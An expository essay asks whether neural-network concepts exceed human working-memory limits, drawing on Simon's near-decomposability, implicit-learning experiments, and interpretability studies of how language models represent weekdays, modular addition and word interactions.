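A large network has too many steps for a person to work through. Someone doing one multiplication per second without stopping would need about 32 years to calculate a single output of a network that uses a billion multiplications. A computer could do the steps faster, but that would not make the intermediate results meaningful in the way that velocity is, and even meaningful ones take time to learn. Halford and colleagues also note that splitting a relation can leave a person with more separate facts to deal with, which may add its own load. Finally, a person may understand every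 step and still be unable to say what the whole calculation does.

The premise that some useful concepts are beyond human grasp has to be about how much a person would have to learn. It is plausible if it means that some of these concepts have so many steps and intermediate results that no one could learn them all, and that no shorter version would do instead.

Finding the steps is also difficult. Simon illustrated this with a safe that has ten dials, each with 100 settings. Someone trying combinations at random would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicked at its correct setting, they would need only about 500. Danhofer and colleagues describe a similar problem in machine learning. Under a standard assumption in cryptography, some functions that are easy to calculate cannot be learned efficiently from examples of inputs and outputs alone, but can be if the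 learner also sees examples of each intermediate step.

Concepts that resist being broken down are hard for machines as well as people, which limits what neural networks can learn. Danhofer and colleagues argue that deep networks succeed because the functions they learn are built from simpler ones. Researchers have shown that, in some cases, networks can learn simple features first during training and later combine them into more complicated ones. If that is typical, most of what networks learn has intermediate steps that researchers could look for, though perhaps far more than anyone could study.

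### Why natural systems often break down well

Simon gave a reason to expect that systems in nature can be broken down well. He imagined a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms let a little through, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those within each room will be about equally warm after a few hours, but the rooms will still differ. After several days the whole building will be at nearly the same temperature. Once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to track later changes.

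Simon called such systems nearly decomposable. Each part behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run the other parts affect it only through some aggregate, such as a room's average temperature, which serves as a chunk. A hundred cubicles could have 4,950 pairwise influences, but if there are ten to a room, only 450 of those pairs share a room. The slow flow of heat between rooms involves at most 45 pairs of rooms. A person can study each room separately and then the building as a whole.

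To explain why such systems are common, Simon told a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. Whenever Tempus stops to answer the telephone, his unfinished watch falls apart. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so he loses only a little work when he is interrupted. If there is a one-in-a-hundred chance of an interruption each time a part is added, Simon estimated that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch, though an exact calculation gives about 2,000. Simon argued that evolution works the same way, so the complex things that have had time to appear are those made of stable smaller things. He also proposed that most things are only weakly connected with most other things, which he called the "empty world hypothesis".

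Later research partly supports Simon. According to Yang (2025), in *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture*, other researchers have found such hierarchies in the metabolism of 43 organisms and the brain activity of 18 volunteers. But Yang says the connections in real complex systems usually do not fall into neat blocks like Simon's rooms. Yang therefore sorts connections by strength and looks for blocks among the strongest first, which requires someone who knows the subject to decide where to divide the levels of strength. *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (2012) likewise describes a continuum from systems that can be broken down completely to systems that cannot be broken down at all. In an introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, Paul Cilliers recalls that the idea of hierarchy "came under pressure" when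 researchers began applying complexity theory to organisations and societies.

A more serious problem, which Simon himself saw, is that people may fail to notice or understand important systems that are complex without being hierarchical, if any exist. Our textbooks would then be full of systems that can be broken down partly because those are the ones we managed to understand. Simon thought evolution explained at least half of the pattern, but did not claim it explained all of it.

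His argument also applies to things that grow or evolve out of stable parts, but training a neural network is a different process. A network that models a nearly decomposable system may learn its parts, but it can also use the weak connections that a person would ignore. Suppose the 100 people in the team example work in ten departments of ten, and the scores between departments are a tenth the size of those within them, but otherwise random. The 4,500 weak scores would still account for about 9% of the variation in team quality. A manager who ignored them would understand most of the system but predict team quality less accurately than a machine that used them all. The top-quark network's advantage may come from weak connections of this kind.

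### An idea that fills 100,000 pages

In the LessWrong comments on the post *AI risk*, EHeller argued that understanding something is different from holding it all in mind, since a person can understand *Moby-Dick* without being able to recite it. Another commenter, The_Duck, replied that there might be useful concepts that take 100,000 pages to write down and have no useful shorter version, where nobody can understand a page without keeping most of the others in working memory.

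Length alone would not put such an idea out of reach, since someone who read 100 pages a day would finish in less than three years. The bigger obstacle is that the pages depend on one another, but dictionaries show that this can sometimes be overcome. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014) mapped which words dictionaries use to define which others. Between 6.5% and 9% of the words form a core in which every word depends, directly or through other definitions, on every other. Nobody could learn these words from the dictionary alone, but a person who learned about 1% of the dictionary's words another way, such as by having someone point at things, could work out the rest from definitions.

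This works because each definition uses only a few words. If every page of the 100,000 depended directly on every other, a reader would need to understand 99,999 of them before the last one made sense. Such a text could consist of pages of random zeros and ones, where the first digit of the message is the parity of the first digits on all the pages, the second is the parity of the second digits, and so on. A reader with only 99,999 of the pages would learn nothing about the message. But someone with the full text could read it one page at a time, keeping the running parities on a single sheet, and the finished sheet would be a one-page version of the idea.

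Pair scores come closer to The_Duck's description. With 500 numbers to a page, the scores for all pairs among 10,000 people would fill 100,000 pages. If the scores followed no pattern, the text would have no shorter exact version, and the importance of any one number would depend on many of the others. A reader could still understand what each number meant without holding the rest in mind, and could calculate the quality of any team with a computer, but would lack an overview. The thought experiment is therefore coherent if "understand" means having an overview, but following the calculation does not require keeping 100,000 pages in working memory.

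Another forum post, *The Power (and limits?) of Chunking*, raises the question of whether the hardest ideas in mathematics must be held entirely in one's head, or whether an ordinary person could understand them after 20 years of writing things down. Writing things down is enough for calculations, but it helps with an overview only if the notes lead to a pattern, like the patience ratings.

It is harder to say whether any useful concept resembles the 100,000 pages. Length alone doesn't rule it out, since about 50 million numbers would be a small neural network by current standards, and networks of that size make useful predictions. But a useful concept rarely has to be exact. A shorter version that is right 99% of the time might give most of the benefit, and Simon's argument suggests that such versions often exist. The value of The_Duck's idea would have to come from millions of small influences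 that follow no pattern and matter too much to leave out. Such an idea seems most likely in subjects with a great many particular facts, such as the associations between words in a language.

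## Implicit learning of patterns people cannot describe

Fluent speakers use many associations between words that they learned by listening and talking but could not list, and most could not state the grammatical rules they follow. Psychologists call this implicit learning, which means becoming sensitive to a pattern without being able to state it. If people can learn relations among more than four variables this way, and if what they learn counts as understanding, then grasping a concept does not always require explicit reasoning about its parts.

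### Letter strings with a hidden grammar

The psychologist Arthur Reber coined the term "implicit learning" in 1967 and devised an experiment that researchers still use. The experimenter draws a diagram of points connected by lettered arrows, and every route from the entrance to an exit spells a permitted string. One version uses the letters M, R, T, V and X, and permits MTTV and VXVRXVT but not MXVT. Participants study a list of permitted strings without knowing that there are any rules. The experimenter then tells them that the strings follow rules and asks them to sort new strings into permitted and forbidden. According to Macmillan's textbook *Implicit Learning*, people usually get 60–70% right, compared with 50% for guessing, but can say very little about the rules. Reber concluded that they had unconsciously worked out the rules.

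Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, showed that much simpler knowledge produces similar scores. In MXVT, an X follows an M, which never happens in a permitted string. Anyone who has noticed which letters follow which can reject the string without knowing the rest of the diagram. To test this, they gave some students 20 permitted strings to study and others only a list of the letter pairs in those strings, such as VR and TT. They left out test strings that began with a forbidden letter, because students who had seen only pairs could not have known which letters may come first. On the remaining strings, students who had studied whole strings scored 59.3% and those who had studied pairs scored 61.0%.

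In a second experiment, half the forbidden strings contained a forbidden pair, and the other half contained only permitted pairs, one of them in the wrong place. Perruchet and Pacteau took the percentage of forbidden strings that students rejected and subtracted the percentage of permitted strings they rejected, so guessing would score zero. The students scored 19.6 on strings with a forbidden pair but only 7.0 on strings with a misplaced one. They had learned a little about order, apparently mostly at the start of the strings.

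They also knew which pairs they had seen. On a six-point scale, other students rated pairs from the strings at 4.4 on average and new pairs at 3.3. The researchers then calculated that a student who rejected every string with an unfamiliar pair would score 18.9, close to the students' actual score of 17.2. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, similarly found that people's judgements of isolated parts of strings could account for how they classified whole strings.

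People may also compare new strings with whole strings they remember. Perruchet's review *Implicit Learning* (2008) describes an experiment in which Vokey and Brooks varied this resemblance independently of whether a string followed the grammar. People were more likely to accept a string that differed from a studied one by only a single letter. But among equally similar strings they still favoured the ones that followed the grammar, so resemblance explains only part of their success. Perruchet attributes most of the rest to a sense of how often small fragments occur across many examples.

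A letter pair relates only two letters, which is well within the limit on explicit reasoning. If these explanations are right, participants could not state the grammar because they had never learned it.

### A target that jumps between four squares

In 1988 Pawel Lewicki, Thomas Hill and Elizabeth Bizot reported a more striking case. An X appeared in one of four squares on a screen, and participants pressed the matching key as fast as they could, 3,600 times. Nobody told them that the sequence consisted of blocks of five. The first two positions in each block were random, and rules determined each of the other three from the two positions before it. For example, after a horizontal move, the X moved vertically to reach the third position in a block but diagonally to reach the fourth.

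With practice, participants became faster on the last three positions than on the first two. When the researchers rearranged the rules, only responses to the last three got worse. All the participants were members of a university psychology department, and none could describe anything close to the actual pattern.

Perruchet, Gallego and Savy (1990), in *A Critical Reappraisal of the Evidence for Unconscious Abstraction of Deterministic Rules*, repeated the experiment with 40 students and found a simpler explanation. The X always moved to a different square, so by chance a third of its moves should have returned it to the square it had just left. Only 10.8% did, and all of these led to the first two positions in a block, because the rules never produced such a move. Horizontal moves were also rare. People react more slowly to rare events, so the students were slower on the first two positions.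 When the move was of neither rare kind, they took almost the same time on the first two positions (428 milliseconds) as on the last two (423). They took 546 milliseconds when the X moved horizontally back to the previous square.

If the students had learned the rule for the third position, they should have slowed there when the rearrangement changed it. They did not, because horizontal moves were as common at that position as before. They slowed only on the fourth and fifth positions, where horizontal moves now occurred for the first time. When half of the students had to guess where the X would go next, they predicted a move back about as often for the last three positions, where it never happened, as for the first two, so they had apparently not noticed the blocks.

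The guesses showed that the students had learned something else. They tended to predict the fourth square after the X had visited the other three. The X covered all four squares in four consecutive appearances 48% of the time, compared with the 40% expected from the rarity of other moves. This regularity relates the next position to three earlier ones, so it involves four variables, but anyone can state it in a sentence. Lewicki's rules were no more complex. Each related a position to the two before it, and the place in the block determined which rule applied, so they involved four variables at most.

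Other hidden rules also produce simpler patterns that people can learn. McGeorge and Burton had people do arithmetic with four-digit numbers that each contained exactly one 3. Afterwards, people tended to mistake new numbers containing a 3 for ones they had seen, although they had not noticed the rule. Wright and Burton pointed out that such numbers repeat digits less often. If the remaining digits are random, about 31% of numbers with one 3 contain a repeated digit, compared with 54% of numbers without a 3. Participants succeeded partly by rejecting numbers with repeated digits. *Processing abstract sequence structure* (2005) makes a similar case about another sequence that follows an abstract rule, and attributes the learning to simple associative predictions.

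In 1992 Lewicki, Hill and Czyzewska made the much broader claim that unconscious learning is faster than conscious thought and better at handling interactions among several variables. If true, this would count against the idea that working memory limits the concepts people can grasp. Their evidence came from experiments in which two features, such as a woman's hair length and her personality, went together in the examples. Participants' later judgements seemed to follow the pairing although none of them had noticed it. In 1997 Hendrickx and colleagues reported that their attempts to reproduce such effects had largely failed. A link between two features would in any case be too simple to show that people can unconsciously learn interactions among many.

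### Sequences that depend on six earlier events

Reaction-time experiments offer better evidence on complex relations, because researchers can control how far back a dependency reaches. Suppose a target goes to square 3 after moving from square 1 to square 2, but goes to square 1 after moving from square 4 to square 2. To predict the next position, a person has to use the last two positions together. Psychologists call this a second-order dependency, and it relates three variables, the last two positions and the next one. A sixth-order dependency relates seven.

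Perruchet's review reports that people learn second-order dependencies quite easily and third-order ones less clearly. In a 1991 study by Cleeremans and McClelland, participants showed no sign of learning a fourth-order dependency after 60,000 trials. But many sequences in this research contain several kinds of pattern at once, which makes it hard to tell what people have learned. Remillard and Clark removed many of these overlaps in *Implicit Learning of First-, Second-, and Third-Order Transition Probabilities* (2001) and found that people could learn all three orders. Remillard extended the result to the fourth order in *Implicit Learning of Second-, Third-, and Fourth-Order Adjacent and Nonadjacent Sequential Dependencies* (2008), and in 2010 reported that people learned fifth- and sixth-order dependencies.

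People can therefore become sensitive to patterns that relate more variables than they can consider together, without necessarily representing how the variables interact. Someone who has often seen the same run of seven positions may respond faster to the last one because the run is familiar, just as a reader who sees "elephan" expects a "t". Perruchet describes models of learning in which frequent combinations become chunks simply because people forget the rare ones. On this account, people learn a sixth-order dependency as they would learn a table, one entry at a time, without having to work out how one position changes the effect of another.

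Remillard and Clark also found that people's knowledge was implicit early in training but became explicit with extended practice, so the patterns people learn most thoroughly may be ones they eventually notice. *Reliability of the serial reaction time task* (Oliveira et al., 2024) found that individual scores on this kind of task were too unstable to be a sensitive measure of differences between people, which makes it hard to tell how many people learn such sequences. Recent work has not tested the most complex patterns in this range. *Underlying Sources of Response-Response Contingency Learning* (2026), a preregistered study of 40 people, used pairs of successive responses, the simplest kind of dependency.

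### Running a sugar factory

In 1984 Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent asked people to manage a simulated sugar factory by repeatedly choosing the number of workers to reach a target output of 9,000 tons. The computer calculated each new output, in thousands of tons, by doubling the number of workers, in hundreds, subtracting the previous output, and adding a small random change. Without the random change, 800 workers would produce 10,000 tons if the previous output was 6,000, but keeping 800 workers would then produce only 6,000.

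With practice, people got better at reaching the target but no better at answering questions about how the factory worked. Explaining the factory to them improved their answers but not their control of it. People can therefore get better at doing something without getting better at explaining it, and vice versa.

The formula behind the factory task relates only the number of workers, the last output and the new one, and anyone who knows it can work out how many workers to hire. The task therefore does not show that people can absorb a relation too complex to state. Later researchers proposed that people mostly remember which choice worked in which situation. This fits Perruchet's review, which notes that people rarely carry over what they learn in such control tasks to a version that looks different.

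### Combining cues by rule or by example

In 1994 Barbara Knowlton, Larry Squire and Mark Gluck studied how people learn to combine several cues. People saw one to three of four cards, predicted rain or sunshine, and improved through feedback. The cards predicted the weather only probabilistically, but each was useful on its own, so a person could do fairly well by following the best card or adding up the clues. Success with four cues therefore does not show that people have learned a four-way interaction.

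Some tasks do require people to learn an interaction. Wills, Barrasin and McLaren used invented facts about food and health. For example, eggs and broccoli might each be healthy alone but cause an allergic reaction together. The rule was that two foods with the same effect have the opposite effect when combined. People with more working memory capacity tended to discover this rule and apply it to new pairs. Those with less relied on what they remembered about the individual foods, which gave the wrong prediction.

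Herzog and Goldwater (2025), in *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences*, describe the same split in other tasks. In one by McDaniel and colleagues, people learn to predict one number from another. The correct answers follow a V shape, but during training people see only values near the bottom of the V. Everyone does well on new values within the practised range. Outside it, rule learners continue the arms of the V upwards, while exemplar learners, who have memorised individual examples, keep predicting the low values they saw in training.

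Herzog and Goldwater gave people three tests of working memory and five tasks that distinguish learning a rule from learning only through examples. People tended to use the same strategy across tasks, and their preference was unrelated to working memory capacity, although some earlier studies had found a link. Rule learners seem to compare examples, and tasks that prompt comparison make it easier to find a common relation. A person who learns a pattern only through examples may therefore be able to grasp the rule with some help, so implicit learning alone does not show that a pattern is too complex to explain.

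### Whether the learning is really unconscious

In 1994 David Shanks and Mark St. John set out two criteria for showing that people are unaware of what they have learned. The information criterion requires researchers to ask about the knowledge that improves performance. Asking Reber's participants to describe the grammar fails this criterion if they relied on letter pairs. The sensitivity criterion requires a test that can detect all the relevant conscious knowledge. Open questions often miss knowledge that people are unsure of or consider trivial.

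Even a recognition test can miss knowledge if people don't try. Reed and Johnson found that people who had practised a sequence could not distinguish it from new ones. Shanks and Johnstone used the same procedure but paid participants for every correct answer, and they recognised the sequence very well.

Another problem is that small experiments can miss awareness that people do have. In contextual cuing, a popular task, people search for a letter T among Ls. Some arrangements recur, and people gradually find the T faster in these. Researchers usually call this learning unconscious because people cannot reliably tell afterwards which arrangements they have seen before. Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2015), in *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning*, reviewed 73 studies with 181 statistical tests of awareness. If nobody had been aware, about 5% of the tests should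 have detected awareness by chance, but 21.5% did. In the 96 tests with enough published detail, people performed on average 0.31 standard deviations above chance.

According to *Regressive research*, which discusses this review, the tests had on average only about a 20% chance of detecting awareness that was present. A conventional test needs about 84 participants to detect an effect of 0.31 standard deviations four times out of five. With 20 participants, as in the first experiment of the 2026 study *Implicit learning of social information in contextual cueing*, it would detect the effect only about a quarter of the time. Analysing only the people who fail an awareness test does not solve the problem either. *Learning to suppress a distractor may not be unconscious* notes that these tests are unreliable, so many people whom researchers classify as unaware probably have some conscious knowledge.

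Vadillo and colleagues' data do not fully support their conclusion that learning in the contextual cuing experiments was conscious. A small average effect could come from a few participants who noticed the repetition, or from a faint sense of familiarity that had little to do with the faster searches. There is also some evidence that people can learn unconsciously. In *Nonconscious Learning From Crowded Sequences*, people learned to associate sequences of symbols with winning or losing money, although the symbols were too crowded together to make out.

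The premise about grasping depends more on whether people can reason about a pattern than on whether they are aware of it. Recognising an arrangement of letters is a form of conscious knowledge, but it does not enable people to explain how the arrangement predicts the position of the T.

### Whether tacit skill counts as grasp

Tacit skill is the ability to use a pattern without being able to explain it. In *The limits of explainability*, Ito argues that we should take it seriously as a form of understanding. An expert skier cannot explain how to ski, and nobody can learn to ski just by reading instructions. People can also tell at a glance whether a stack of blocks is likely to fall, although working this out exactly would take complicated calculation. Ito thinks words often convey only a summary of what a person knows.

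Tacit skill can give people accurate predictions and fast recognition. Language shows that it can also generalise and let people correct mistakes. A native speaker can judge a sentence nobody has said before, notice that something is wrong with it and fix it without knowing the rule.

Laboratory evidence suggests that unconscious generalisation mostly involves simple relations. In 1969 Reber consistently replaced each letter of the grammar with another, and people still classified the new strings better than chance. Perruchet explains this by the pattern of repetitions, since a string such as MTTV still has a double letter in the middle after translation. Seven-month-old infants notice such patterns too. After hearing made-up phrases such as "gatiti" and "linana", they listened longer to "wofewo" than to "wofefe", which has the familiar pattern. But people's scores usually fall when the letters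 change, and Gomez found that only those with enough explicit knowledge of the rules succeeded with new letters. What people learn while simply reacting to a target usually does not transfer to a sequence that looks different.

Explicit rules also matter in education. Herzog and Goldwater describe studies of university biology and chemistry courses. In these studies, exemplar learners did as well as rule learners on exam questions about material they had already seen, but rule learners did better when they had to apply their knowledge to something new.

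Halford, Wilson and Phillips make a similar distinction in *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective*. The preference for B over D that pigeons learn from training on overlapping pairs also appears in people, but it weakens when C is offered as well, which should not happen if they had the whole order in mind. Halford and his colleagues exempt learned associations from their theory's limit, and they would not say that someone with only such preferences had mastered transitive inference.

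There is good reason to keep explicit reasoning about how the parts relate as a condition for grasping a concept, because it lets a person anticipate where their answers will fail. In the V-shaped task, exemplar learners had no warning that their answers would fail outside the practised range. Someone with only tacit skill is in much the same position as someone who consults a reliable machine. They can get an answer for each case, and find out what would happen if something were different by trying it, but they cannot say why. A defender of tacit understanding could still reply that this condition only reflects a choice of definition. If "grasp" included tacit skill, Remillard's experiments would suggest that people can grasp relations among seven variables, and grandmasters who learn a chess program's patterns from examples might grasp them without being able to explain them.

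Tacit skill may still help people reach an explicit understanding. Linguists work out explicit rules partly by asking themselves and other speakers which sentences sound right. A person who had learned to imitate a neural network's judgements could likewise invent test cases, compare their own reactions and look for a rule. This can work only if there is a rule to find. A manager with perfect intuition for 4,950 unrelated pair scores could test any number of teams and learn only the scores.

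## Dimensions of a representation versus number of related variables

Researchers study what a neural network has learned by examining its internal activity, and they often report how many dimensions a concept takes up there. This representational dimensionality is the number of independent directions in the activity that the network uses to encode the concept. It can be confused with the complexity measure of Halford and colleagues, which also counts dimensions but defines a dimension as an argument of a relation, so a proportion has four.

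The size of a number is a single variable, even if a language model encodes it in five dimensions, so the five dimensions don't show that the concept exceeds the human limit on related variables.

### Features as directions

The activity of one layer of a neural network is a list of numbers, often thousands, which researchers treat as a point in a space with one axis per number. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in this space, and the activity is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by that feature's strength. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, define a feature as anything that assigns a single number to a text, such as whether it is a question or is about dogs.

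A layer can store far more features than it has neurons, as long as only a few are present in any one text. Garg and colleagues proved that the number of neurons needed grows roughly as the square of the number of features present at once, but only logarithmically with the total number of features.

### Days of the week on a circle

On this hypothesis each feature takes up one dimension, but Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) showed in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that some need more. They call a feature reducible if it splits into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that never occur together, such as labels for different breeds of dog. This resembles the reduction test, but it examines how points are distributed in the network's activity, not how variables depend on one another.

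Engels and colleagues found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle. A position on a circle has two coordinates, the cosine and the sine of an angle. If Monday is at 0° and each day adds about 51°, Tuesday and Sunday both have a cosine of 0.62 and differ only in their sine. The circle also puts Sunday next to Monday, whereas a straight line would put them at opposite ends.

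The day of the week is one variable with seven values. Representing it as a point on a circle takes two coordinates, but they cannot vary independently because the angle determines both. "Two days after Monday is Wednesday" relates three variables.

Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circle. They asked 49 questions, such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. Moving the activity to a different day's place on the circle changed the answers almost as much as replacing the activity of the whole layer. GPT-2 also has the circle but got only eight right, compared with the seven expected from guessing.

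*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months by ordinary addition rather than by moving round the circle. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in their layer, do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. When the researchers copied the relevant activity from questions about months into plain addition problems, the model gave the predicted total, such as 14, or that total plus 100, in more than 60% of cases. The model often had the right total even when it named the wrong month, so some of its mistakes came from the conversion.

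A circle also suggests that the point halfway between Monday and Tuesday means something, perhaps Monday night. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" lies slightly towards Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this by pushing Llama-3.1-8B's activity halfway towards a neighbouring day and asking when a train would leave. This changed the predicted time by about a minute, while an equally large push in a direction outside the plane of the circle changed it by one to two hours. When a sentence left the day uncertain, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activity moved towards the centre of the circle rather than along the arc between the two days.

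Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to form a circle. An accurate description uses seven days and ordinary addition, so it is easier to grasp than the one the picture suggests.

### Addition with waves

The clock-like method does occur in smaller networks. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer network to add whole numbers modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. For example, 50 + 80 is 130, which wraps round to 17. The network saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually answered nearly all the others correctly, so it had not just memorised sums. Nanda and colleagues worked out its method from its internal activity and weights:

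1. The network turns each number into an angle and stores the angle's cosine and sine. At frequency *k*, the number *a* becomes *k* × *a*/113 full turns. At frequency 14, 50 becomes six full turns and 70°, and 80 becomes nine full turns and 328°. Full turns make no difference, so the angles are 70° and 328°.
2. It adds the two angles, *x* and *y*, without ever calculating them, by using the identities cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* and sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*. The results are the cosine and sine of 398°, which is the same as 38°.
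3. It compares this total with the angle *z* of every possible answer. The score for each answer is cos(*x* + *y* − *z*), which equals cos(*x* + *y*) cos *z* + sin(*x* + *y*) sin *z*. The highest possible score is 1, when the angles match. At frequency 14, the number 17 has an angle of 38°, so it scores 1.
4. It adds up the scores from several frequencies, because one frequency barely separates some answers. At frequency 14, the wrong answers 9 and 25 both score 0.998. The network uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, 17 scores 5, while 9 and 25 score only about 1.4.

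A representation made of five cosines and five sines has ten dimensions, but the relation is ternary because it connects only two numbers and their sum. It also can't be reduced to relations between pairs. Any two of the three numbers can take any values, so listing the allowed pairs would not rule out any combination of the three.

The number of dimensions also varies between networks that compute the same relation. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that networks like Nanda's use three to eight frequencies, while a simpler type of one-layer network uses every available frequency. The number available is about half the modulus, so for a modulus of 113, that would be 56 frequencies and 112 dimensions. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also found the same identities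 in a different type of network, an image generator that had learned modular addition from pictures.

### One direction for many variables

A concept represented by a single direction can still depend on many variables at once. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) note in *MaxBench* that one direction is often enough to control whether a language model refuses a request. But that direction holds only the result, and whether a request deserves refusal depends on how its words combine. "Kill" is alarming before "my neighbour" and harmless before "the frozen program", and even "kill my neighbour" may be harmless in a request for help with the plot of a novel.

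A feature of this kind is a chunk, like the speed on a car's dial, because later layers can use its value without access to whatever produced it. Researchers who find the direction can read the value too, but they still don't know how the words determine it. A network could also store the quality of a team of 100 people in one direction, although a full explanation of that quality might require a score for each of the 4,950 pairs.

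*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) measured both kinds of mismatch in the same models. The models represented the size of a number along four or five directions, and the most important one accounted for 40–62% of the variation. Their representation of bracket depth, the number of brackets still open at a given point in a text, was nearly one-dimensional, although depth depends on every earlier bracket. This mismatch is mild, because each bracket only adds or subtracts one, so a person can keep a running count. The one-dimensional pattern did not carry over reliably to text unlike the training examples.

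| Concept | Directions in the network | What the concept depends on or relates |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the week | 2 | One variable |
| Size of a number | 4–5 | One variable |
| Addition modulo 113 | 10 | Three variables |
| Bracket depth | About 1 | Every earlier bracket |
| Whether to refuse a request | Often 1 | Many words in combination |

### The shapes researchers find

Engels and colleagues found few multi-dimensional features they could interpret, and could not tell whether such features were rare or their method missed them. Later work suggests there are many more. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to break the activity of the language model Qwen 3.5 into components that can each span several dimensions. Much of the structure was one-dimensional, and five dimensions captured most components well,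 but a long tail of components had more complicated shapes.

Some components were simple cones, including one for particular years. Others were clusters, such as one for references to the United States, with a small group for each part of the abbreviation "U.S.". In one component the word "drug" lay between common addictions such as coffee, smoking and alcohol. People can easily understand all of these once described, although the researchers chose which examples to present.

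*Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) studied how language models encode dates, durations and times of day. It found circles, lines and clusters that were similar across models of different sizes and makers but changed with the question the model had to answer. Adding noise to the directions containing these shapes made the models reason worse, while the same noise in random directions had almost no effect. The models therefore seem to use the shapes, but the study looked mainly for shapes that fit into three dimensions.

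These counts depend partly on the method. Most components had few dimensions when Dooms and colleagues limited how many ingredients each component could combine, but most had many when they removed the limit. Versions of their method that differed in only one setting agreed on 15–50% of individual components, although they agreed on more than 90% of the overall space when the settings were similar.

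Counting features has the same problem, because a long list of features may describe a single simple variable. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes how a language model keeps track of the number of characters in a line of text. The researchers' tool divided this one quantity among many overlapping features, each active over a range of counts. Tools of different sizes divided it in much the same way, but some ranges also split into several features according to the width of the line.

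### When a simple description is enough

One way to check a description of a network is to replace part of the network's activity with what the description predicts and see whether the network still works. Nanda and colleagues did this with the network trained on modular addition, replacing the activity of 433 of its 512 neurons with simple formulas that each use a single frequency. The network's error rose by only 3%, and it gave as many correct answers as before. Keeping only the ten directions halved the error, and removing them made the network perform worse than guessing.

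So the description of the method includes everything the network needs, and a person can grasp it. All five frequencies follow the same rule, so a learner can understand one and apply the rule to the rest, without considering ten numbers together. However, the analysis took a great deal of work by hand, even though the network was tiny and its task was known.

Descriptions of concepts in language models leave out more. Appapogu and colleagues compared ten ways of locating concepts such as animals and countries in a model's activity. Regions with several dimensions controlled the output more reliably than single directions, mostly because their centres were better placed. But no method consistently worked better than asking the model to write about the concept, so the regions may miss part of it.

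Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured how context changes the way 23 language models encode words. They put each of about 1,000 words into a neutral sentence and then into sentences that drew attention to some aspect of the word, such as its category or the feelings it evokes. The leading direction accounted for only 7–15% of the change, whereas a single direction would account for nearly all of it if context shifted every word in the same way.

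The rest was systematic. Abstract words moved in more varied directions than concrete ones, and the pattern of movement in one model helped to predict the movement in others. A description that gives each word one fixed direction, plus one shift for each context, would therefore miss this structure, which the models probably use.

People might still be able to grasp what is missing. It could consist of many separate effects of context, which a person could learn one at a time, or of effects that appear only when several words occur together. Both kinds could span the same number of directions, so telling them apart requires changing the words and checking whether their effects add up.

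## Measuring interaction order in trained networks

Researchers usually check this by hiding some of the words, running the network again and comparing the results. This measures interaction order directly, but the answer depends on several of their choices.

### Hiding words and comparing the scores

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use the example of a film review containing the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that give each word its own share of the rating treat "never" and "fails" as positive words, although only the combination is positive.

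Suppose a network gives the sentence a rating of 2 as it stands, −2 with "never" hidden, 0 with "fails" hidden and 1 with both hidden. When "fails" is visible, adding "never" raises the rating by 4. When "fails" is hidden, adding "never" lowers it by 1. The difference between these effects, 5, is the interaction between the two words.

Researchers hide a word by replacing it with a placeholder or with a list of numbers meant to carry no information. For a language model, the score is usually log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives to a particular next word. A probability of 50% scores 0, and one of 90% scores about 2.2.

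Let v(T) be the score when only the words in group T are visible, and let |T| be the number of words in the group. The interaction of a group S is then:

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T)

The sum covers every group T of words from S, including S itself and the empty group. For three words, it is the score with all three visible, minus the three scores with two visible, plus the three scores with one visible, minus the score with none visible. A reader could do the same calculation on the cake ratings in the bakery graphs.

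Two simple rules show how the formula works:

| Words visible | Score if all three are needed | Score if any two suffice |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | 0 | 0 |
| Two | 0 | 1 |
| Three | 1 | 1 |

If all three words are needed, each pair has an interaction of 0 and the triple has 1 − 0 + 0 − 0 = 1. If any two suffice, each pair has an interaction of 1 and the triple has 1 − 3 + 0 − 0 = −2. The triple's interaction is negative because the three pairs add up to 3 when all the words are visible, but the score is only 1. The second rule therefore has an interaction order of three, even though two words are always enough.

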